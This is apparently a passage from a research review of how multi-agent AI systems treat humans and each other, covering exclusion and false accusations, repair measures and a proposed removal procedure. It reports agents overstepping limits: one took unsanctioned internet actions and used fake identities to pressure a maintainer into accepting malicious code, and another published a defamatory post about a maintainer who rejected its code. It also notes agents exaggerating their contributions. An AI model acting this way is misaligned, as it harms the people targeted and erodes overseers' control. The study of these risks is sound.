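| Both kinds of tampering | 6.02 | 2.88 | 2.22 |

In the last kind of table, agents with doubts planted in their memory treated supposed humans about as badly as they treated other agents. Their average choice was close to column 3, which gives the groupmate 11 points and takes 10 from the outsider, while column 7 takes two points from each.

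Wang and colleagues conclude that agents may be biased against humans when they are unsure whether they are dealing with one. This has some support, since the planted notes express doubt more than certainty. But the bias returned only after tampering. Agents were told outright in the false profile that no real humans were taking part, and an agent that believes this is not knowingly disfavoring people. Agents also read in the prompt that their own outcome depended on how others allocated points to them, so they may have favored groupmates to get the same treatment back.

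A more ordinary risk arises when people send agents to act for them in a market. Because the agents deal with other agents, they may not treat them as gently as they would treat humans, even though a person bears the loss. No experiment has tested this, but one easily could by telling an agent that the outsider is another agent and varying whether a named person receives the outsider's points.

People can also lose out when the agent choosing between them knows nothing about who they are. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five older models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions in 77% to 95% of trials, while human judges preferred them in 36%. A seller who writes their own listing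 would be at a disadvantage if buyers used such models to choose. The models can have this preference for a style without having any view of humans as a group.

### When a person stands in the way

Some agents have acted against particular people. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used several invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

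Reports of this incident differ on how many agents pressured the maintainer. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, writes that Anthropic agents coordinated while applying the pressure. AISI reports that a single agent operated all the accounts, and that coordination between separate agents was a different finding, in which one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. To the maintainer, several strangers seemed to want the same thing. On a public platform, the number of accounts that agree can therefore be even less informative than the number of votes in a closed group, where each vote at least comes from a different agent.

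The agent was trying to complete its task, and the maintainer, toward whom AISI identified no hostility, controlled something it treated as necessary. The setup also made the agent's behavior more likely, because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules.

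Another maintainer faced a more personal attack outside of testing. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes rejecting code from an agent called MJ Rathbun because his plotting library, matplotlib, required a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent's account then published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. The account later apologized.

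Shambaugh thinks it unlikely that a person ordered the attack. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* was more cautious, since nobody could rule out a human pretending to be an agent. The operator later came forward. A Hacker News comment quotes the operator, who pointed to two lines in the agent's configuration, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", but didn't know when some of the lines had appeared or changed. Instructions like these make the attack less spontaneous, even if nobody chose its target.

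### Records that other systems reuse

Shambaugh worries more that another AI system might find the post and repeat its accusation as fact, for example when an employer asks a chatbot to review his job application. He gives no example of this happening. Soon afterward, however, the news site Ars Technica covered the attack and printed false quotations from Shambaugh. 404 Media reports that one of the reporters had mistaken ChatGPT's paraphrase of Shambaugh's blog for Shambaugh's own words. The site withdrew the article the same day.

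Agents do use what strangers leave online. The agent that offered to collaborate in AISI's test also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, although the agents were meant to work independently. The instructions were useful to the later agents and concerned a task, so this case doesn't show that agents would spread a false warning about a peer in the same way. Arslan's simulated supply chains are closer evidence of that, because a separate auditor accepted false suspicions that the agents had written in their reports.

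The remaining step is for a false record to follow an agent from one job to another. In a small group, the damage might end when somebody clears the memory files. In a marketplace with shared ratings, coordinators that had never worked with the agent could act on the record, with little reason to check it. If the agent then got no work, it would have no chance to improve its record, like peer B in the delegation example.

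### Why deployment could make exclusion rarer

Agents are widely used, but they mostly don't deal with each other. Bansal and colleagues cite shopping agents such as OpenAI's Operator, which browses websites for customers, and support agents such as Amazon's Rufus, which answers customers' questions. In 2025, developers still designed such agents on the assumption that the other side of a sale was not an agent. OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers when Shambaugh wrote about it. A United Nations University article credits OpenClaw with making agents available to anyone who could type a WhatsApp message.

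Widely used agents may not have lasting relationships with each other. An agent that books a table for its owner may never meet the same peer twice, and without shared records it would have no history on which to base favoritism. Chen's results suggest that labels alone have only a modest effect on most models when giving leaves the agent with less.

Many working systems also have a coordinator that hands out tasks and collects the results. Workers that report only to the coordinator have little occasion to form alliances or vote anyone out. A specific task also gives them something to do other than judge each other, unlike in Mafia or the Village's sabotage game. Anthropic observes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, with clear requests and responses, and struggle more when they must treat each other as lasting peers.

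Mixing models from different companies should weaken a shared bias, but it might also divide a group by model. Żatuchin found little sign of such division when models didn't know who had written a text. On average, models chose their own model's text 1.9 percentage points more often (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6) than predicted from each writer's general appeal and each chooser's general habits. The study would have detected a five-point preference 97% of the time, but could easily have missed one of two or three points. Blocs like those in *Prompted Identity* may therefore depend on displaying the models' family names.

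### Why scale could make it worse

A central coordinator removes quarrels between workers, but it alone chooses which agents to use. If it wrongly excludes an agent, no other agent can correct the mistake by giving that agent work. The agents under it may not object. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under a coordinator contributed to their deference to other agents during an unsanctioned cyberattack in 2026. Anderson also expects trouble if developers reward each agent for its share of a group's success, because an agent could then gain by exaggerating its own contribution. It might also gain by disparaging a peer's work, though nobody has shown this.

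Copies of the same model create a further problem because they tend to make the same choice. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of a shared project the same name. In another, agents competing for a limited job queue flooded it, and one run had 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models, but still to act more alike than people would in the same situation.

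Suppose 1,000 coordinators each have a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting a capable agent. If they judge independently, about 20 will reject it, and almost never more than 35. If they are copies of one model that read the same record and respond identically, there is a 2% chance that all 1,000 will reject it and a 98% chance that none will. The average number of rejections is the same, but when all the copies reject the agent, neither it nor the person it represents has another coordinator to turn to.

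Large groups of one model can also settle on a choice more predictably than small ones, as Flint and colleagues found with words. Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, notes that the researchers see mixed models and realistic networks as the next things to test. Until someone tests them, it is unclear how far a deployment with several models and few direct contacts would behave like one large group.

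If several coordinators have stopped using the same agent, an operator can already check whether each decided from its own experience or all relied on one shared record. The operator can then give the agent a few ordinary tasks under a new name. If it does them well and the coordinators start using it again, the record under its old name was keeping it out.

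## How do targeted agents react, and what reduces the damage?

In Chen's experiments, most agents mistreated by their own group stopped sharing and paid to leave. Chen wrote the mistreatment into the agents' logs, so the experiments show how agents react to mistreatment but not whether a group would start it.

Each society first played ten real rounds of the point-sharing game. Chen then gave every agent several alternative versions of the next five rounds. In one, two named members of the agent's own group target it while the rest go along. In another, the other group excludes, blames and robs the agent's whole group. A control version contains only neutral events. Each agent's earlier history is the same in every version, so differences between versions come from the added rounds.

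The agents then divided points again, with the option to keep them, and rated how strongly they identified with each group on a questionnaire, using a scale from 1 to 7. Chen subtracted the rating for the other group from the rating for the agent's own group, for a score from −6 to +6.

### Withdrawing and leaving

After two groupmates mistreated an agent, this score fell by 3 to 9 points, from strongly positive to negative, in all fifteen OpenAI models. In 14 of the models, an agent that had to divide points between one of the offenders and an uninvolved outsider gave the offender almost nothing. In 12, the agent also gave far less to its other groupmates.

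Most victims withdrew rather than turning to the other group. In 13 models, they kept eight or nine of their ten points. In a real group, this could make things worse, because peers that see only the withdrawal may take it for selfishness. In Muralidharan and colleagues' game, for example, agents that contributed less than their groupmates got worse ratings.

In societies with three groups, Chen also let agents give up three of their ten points to change groups. After neutral rounds, no agents did so in 13 of the 15 models. After their own group mistreated them, 92% to 100% of agents did so in 14 of the 15.

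When the mistreatment came from another group, agents' statements did not reliably predict their actions. No gpt-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra agent said it would leave, but all of them paid to leave. Most agents that left joined the neutral third group. In societies with only two groups, leaving would have meant joining the persecutors, and almost no agent said it would leave. An observer of a two-group society could therefore conclude that agents were loyal to their group when they only lacked an acceptable alternative.

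On the questionnaire, mistreated agents still rated their mood at the bottom of the scale after three neutral rounds. These ratings are not evidence of feeling, because a language model is likely to continue a log of mistreatment with a low number. The points that agents kept or gave up are better evidence of how they would act, though those choices were also responses to a written record.

### Apology, restitution and reprimand

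The damage did not fade by itself. Agents that only watched two groupmates mistreat another also identified less with the group afterward, and their drop was about half as large as the victim's.

Chen tried three repairs in the round after the mistreatment ended: the offenders apologized, they returned the points they had taken, or the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. The table shows how agents running on gpt-5.6-terra treated and rated their group at round 30.

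| Repair | Favoritism toward own group | Stated identification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | −1.3 |
| Apology | 6.1 | −0.1 |
| Points returned | 6.9 | +0.3 |
| Reprimand by the rest of the group | 9.3 | +1.6 |

The reprimand worked best in 14 of the 15 models, but it did not always restore a positive identification score. Astra's rose from −3.9 to only −0.9. Scores right after the mistreatment also varied between sets of runs. o4-mini's was about zero in the repair runs, so the finding that identification turned negative in every model is less certain for o4-mini. The victims did not forgive the offenders after any repair, and in the stronger models victims still gave offenders almost nothing at round 30.

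Chen attributes the reprimand's success to conformity, since it shows the victim what the group accepts. The victim may also have learned that the others are less likely to go along with mistreatment again. The reprimand was also the only repair in which the bystanders did anything. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could have the bystanders apologize for going along but not criticize the offenders.

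In Chen's experiment, the script made the offenders guilty. Reprimands are risky outside the experiment because a group acting on a false accusation would be using the same influence against an innocent agent.

### Punishing a member but not its group

Agents can punish one peer without punishing its groupmates. In another scripted episode, a member of each agent's own group cheated and was caught. In 14 of the 15 models, the cheater's share fell to zero, and 96% to 100% of agents paid a point to disavow it publicly. Favoritism toward uninvolved groupmates changed by less than one point in 14 models. Among the Claude models, every Haiku 4.5 agent paid to disavow the cheater, compared with 12% of Sonnet 5.5 agents and no Opus 5.5 agents.

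Victims of mistreatment, by contrast, had withdrawn from their whole group. One difference is that the rest of the group had gone along with the mistreatment but had no part in the cheating. This fits Chen's view that agents respond to what they have seen the group do. But the mistreatment also lasted five rounds and targeted the agent itself, which could also explain the withdrawal.

Agents also sanctioned the same cheating less often when the other members excused it. The share that paid to disavow the cheater fell to 44% in gpt-4.1, 42% in gpt-4o and 8% in o3. Some models also gave a cheater from their own group 1 to 4.3 points more than they gave an outsider who had cheated. A group can therefore punish only the member who cheated and still be unfair, because another member who did the same thing might escape punishment.

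### What prevention costs

Besides repair, which comes after the harm, researchers have tested several measures that could stop a false or excessive accusation earlier. The tests used different tasks, so their results can't be ranked on one scale.

| Measure | Test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remind agents of possible harm | 500 agents asked about reposting | May discourage fair criticism |
| Require evidence before a removal | Votes on one law, with different notes | Slower removals |
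| Hide labels or names | Sharing games and debates | Loss of useful reputations |
| Collect private judgments first | Failed runs with a known culprit | More computing |
| Separate observations from accusations | Planted faults in a chain | Loss of correct suspicions |
| Give the auditor raw records | Planted faults in a chain | More to read and store |

### A reminder before posting

The easiest measure is to add a sentence to the prompt. Hashemi and Macy call their version Chain of Social Thought, after chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. They split 500 Chirper.ai agents that had posted toxic material into two equal groups with nearly the same average toxicity. They asked each agent whether it would share one of its own toxic posts again, but first gave one group an extra instruction: "consider how your post can affect others emotion."

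Agents that read the instruction said they were 43% less willing to share the post, but Hashemi and Macy did not track what the agents posted afterwards. Their actions could differ greatly from their statements, since Chen's agents paid to leave groups they had said they would stay in. The instruction also hints at the desired answer.

The posts were toxic but did not necessarily attack another agent, so the effect on targeting is unknown. A reminder about feelings could also make an agent hold back a justified warning about a peer that invents test results. A fair trial would use both false and accurate accusations and count how many of each the agents still post.

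### Evidence before a vote

Rules about evidence reduce exclusion more directly. In Rehm's replayed votes, a note requiring due process lowered support for removing a peer in all eight models. A note that the removed agent would not survive lowered support by more than ten points in only three of them.

Voters can ignore a note about due process. An operator who wants to enforce due process should have the software reject any proposal that doesn't cite a log entry, rather than rely on voters to notice that the citation is missing.

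Delay is the main drawback. In the fishery games, all seven groups that first removed a member within three rounds avoided starvation, compared with only one of the six that waited until the seventh round or later. The numbers are small, and groups able to act early may have been doing better anyway. When a group would remove a member because resources are scarce, a shared reserve can make the removal unnecessary, as it mostly did for Rehm, but somebody has to supply the reserve.

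### What to hide from the group

Hiding group labels removed the bias in Lee's simulation, and new names removed most of it in Chen's when the labels were hidden too. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) tested a similar measure, hiding who wrote each answer, in debates where agents revise their answers after reading their peers' answers. This removes cues that make an agent defer to a peer or trust its own answer too much. The identity bias could grow with more peers and built up over more rounds, so hiding authorship should matter most in large groups and long discussions.

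But anonymity also reduces useful influence. In the debates, it made agents less likely to abandon correct answers but also, to a lesser degree, less likely to correct wrong ones. In a working group, an agent with a new name also can't be linked to its past behavior. The stronger models in Chen's study favored a generous outsider over a stingy groupmate, which they could not have done without being able to tell the two apart.

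A new name can also put a good agent at a disadvantage. In 11 of Chen's 15 models, agents dividing points between an established member and a newcomer gave the established member about nine points and the newcomer about one. It is therefore usually better to remove the group label from both the prompt and the log, but keep stable names attached to records of what each agent did. Names can still be hidden for a single judgment, such as a review of one piece of code.

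### Asking each agent separately

Agents can also help find a fault, provided they judge it before reading each other's suspicions. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz et al., 2026) tested this with three models. One setting was a simulated trading firm of twelve agents, with one fault planted per run. Each agent reviewed its own work and its peers', then voted privately on the culprit. In other versions, each agent also read everyone's reviews before voting, or read them and questioned its peers. The table shows how often the result was correct.

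| Model | One outside evaluator | Private votes after own review | After reading all reviews | After also questioning peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 85.3% | 36.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 83.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2% | 66.7% | 53.9% | 50.0% |

After reading the reviews, agents cast more votes for an innocent agent, the Fundamentals Analyst. The analyst used the firm's data feed, which contained financial results from after the simulated date. This was harmless, but most reviews mentioned it, and agents that had read them often added the analyst to their list of suspects. Many also kept the real culprit on the list, but the analyst now had as many votes as the culprit, or more. With DeepSeek, the share of unanimous votes rose from 0% to 55% while accuracy fell by 49 points.

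The size of this effect depends on the setting. On the two other sets of failures that Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used, reading the reviews made votes more alike but did not significantly change accuracy. Their method also receives the true number of culprits and always names that many. This may explain part of its lead over the single evaluator, and it leaves the method with no way to report that nobody was at fault. A group using the method to decide whether to remove an agent would need that option.

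Private reviews followed by a vote used 5 to 23 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as a single evaluator in the two settings with planted faults. In the trading firm, letting the agents question each other raised this to about 80 to 110 times. Leaving out the discussion would save money, and in this test it would also have made the group right more often.

### Suspicions, raw records and replays

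An outside auditor needs similar protection from the group's opinion. When Arslan deleted the line in the agents' reports that named a suspected origin, the auditor did better if the suspicion was wrong and worse if it was right. For the two stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the loss from deleting a correct suspicion ranged from 1.5 to 30 points. Arslan suggests putting the suspicion in a separate field. The operator could then reveal it after the auditor has reached its own view.

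Giving the auditor raw documents instead of the agents' reports has a similar trade-off, since it removes good leads as well as bad ones. When the Claude agents had missed the true source of a fault, the auditor found it 69.4% of the time from the documents and 8.7% from the reports. When they had named it, the auditor found it 69.1% of the time from the documents and 80.6% from the reports. A simpler change is to reword the question. Telling the auditor that there might or might not be a defect, instead of asserting one, raised its accuracy on faulty GPT-4.1 Mini runs from 26.0% to 38.2%.

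Raw records are only useful if nobody has altered them. *Audita* (Du and Yiran Chen, 2026) describes a system in which each agent signs its messages and cites the messages it acted on. The software stores the messages in a log that reveals later changes. After an accident, it first checks whether the effect of each command reached the outcome. It then reruns the events with a suspect command changed to see whether the accident still happens. Finally, it checks separately whether the agent broke a rule that applied to it, since an agent can cause harm while following its rules.

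This separation matters most when nobody is to blame. In 300 simulated robot accidents without a culprit, the system accused nobody. Language models acting as judges named someone every time, although their prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. When Du and Chen forged entries in an unsigned copy of the log, an analysis of that copy blamed an innocent party in all 450 attempts, while the verdict from the signed version did not change.

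Such certainty requires events that can be rerun exactly, which commercial models accessed over the internet usually don't allow. With those models, the system can only repeat the run many times and estimate how often the outcome changes. The computing needed also doubles with each additional suspect command. On ordinary logs that could not be rerun, the method identified the responsible agent 40.8% of the time, no better than the language-model judges. All the evidence comes from simulations. The verdict also depends on which duties the operator has written down, and changing only those duties reversed the finding of fault in 69.8% of cases.

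### A proposed procedure for removing an agent

The following procedure is a proposal. It combines measures that researchers have tested separately, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Evidence. The accuser describes a specific act and cites the log entries that show it. It records whom it suspects in a separate field. The other agents review the same entries privately before they see the suspicion, and they can answer "nobody" or "can't tell".
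2. Reply. The accused agent sees the evidence and can point to records that the accuser missed. The group treats the reply as a source of facts to check. It doesn't count an apology as proof of guilt or a confident denial as proof of innocence, because in the AI Village an innocent agent apologized and a guilty one denied its confession.
3. Independent check. A person, or an agent on a different model, examines the raw record without knowing the group's opinion. The first question is whether anything went wrong, and only then who caused it. The checker also traces whether the accused agent misread its input or faithfully passed on an earlier mistake, a distinction that Guo and colleagues build into their method. If the run can be repeated, the checker gives the same task to another agent.
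4. Time limit. Until the check is finished, the operator suspends only the access that could cause harm. The suspension ends on a set date unless the check confirms the fault. A confirmed fault leads to a restriction in proportion to the harm, with a date for review.
5. Corrected records. If the accusation was false, the operator attaches the correction to every memory file and shared document that repeats it. The members who supported the accusation announce the correction to the group. The operator then checks whether the agent is getting its usual share of messages and tasks again.

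The last step is necessary because ending a suspension doesn't undo its effects. Chen's mistreated agents had not recovered after fifteen neutral rounds in which no repair was made, and one Village agent's memory still described Claude Code's real technical failure as a false claim. The advice to have the group announce the correction is based on Chen's result with reprimands, but Chen did not test such an announcement on an agent that the group had wrongly accused.

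The procedure would have given GPT-5 a better chance in the Village's sabotage game. DeepSeek-V3.2 would have had to explain how it turned irregular spaces into letters, and a checker could then have tried the same method on other scripts with similarly irregular spacing. The checker would probably have found the same "signature" there by chance.

These steps take longer than the five minutes the Village's agents had. Fully checking every complaint would also let one agent take up the group's time with accusations, so the operator could require a minimum of evidence before starting a check. If an agent is deleting files or leaking passwords, the operator should suspend its access at once and do the other steps afterwards.
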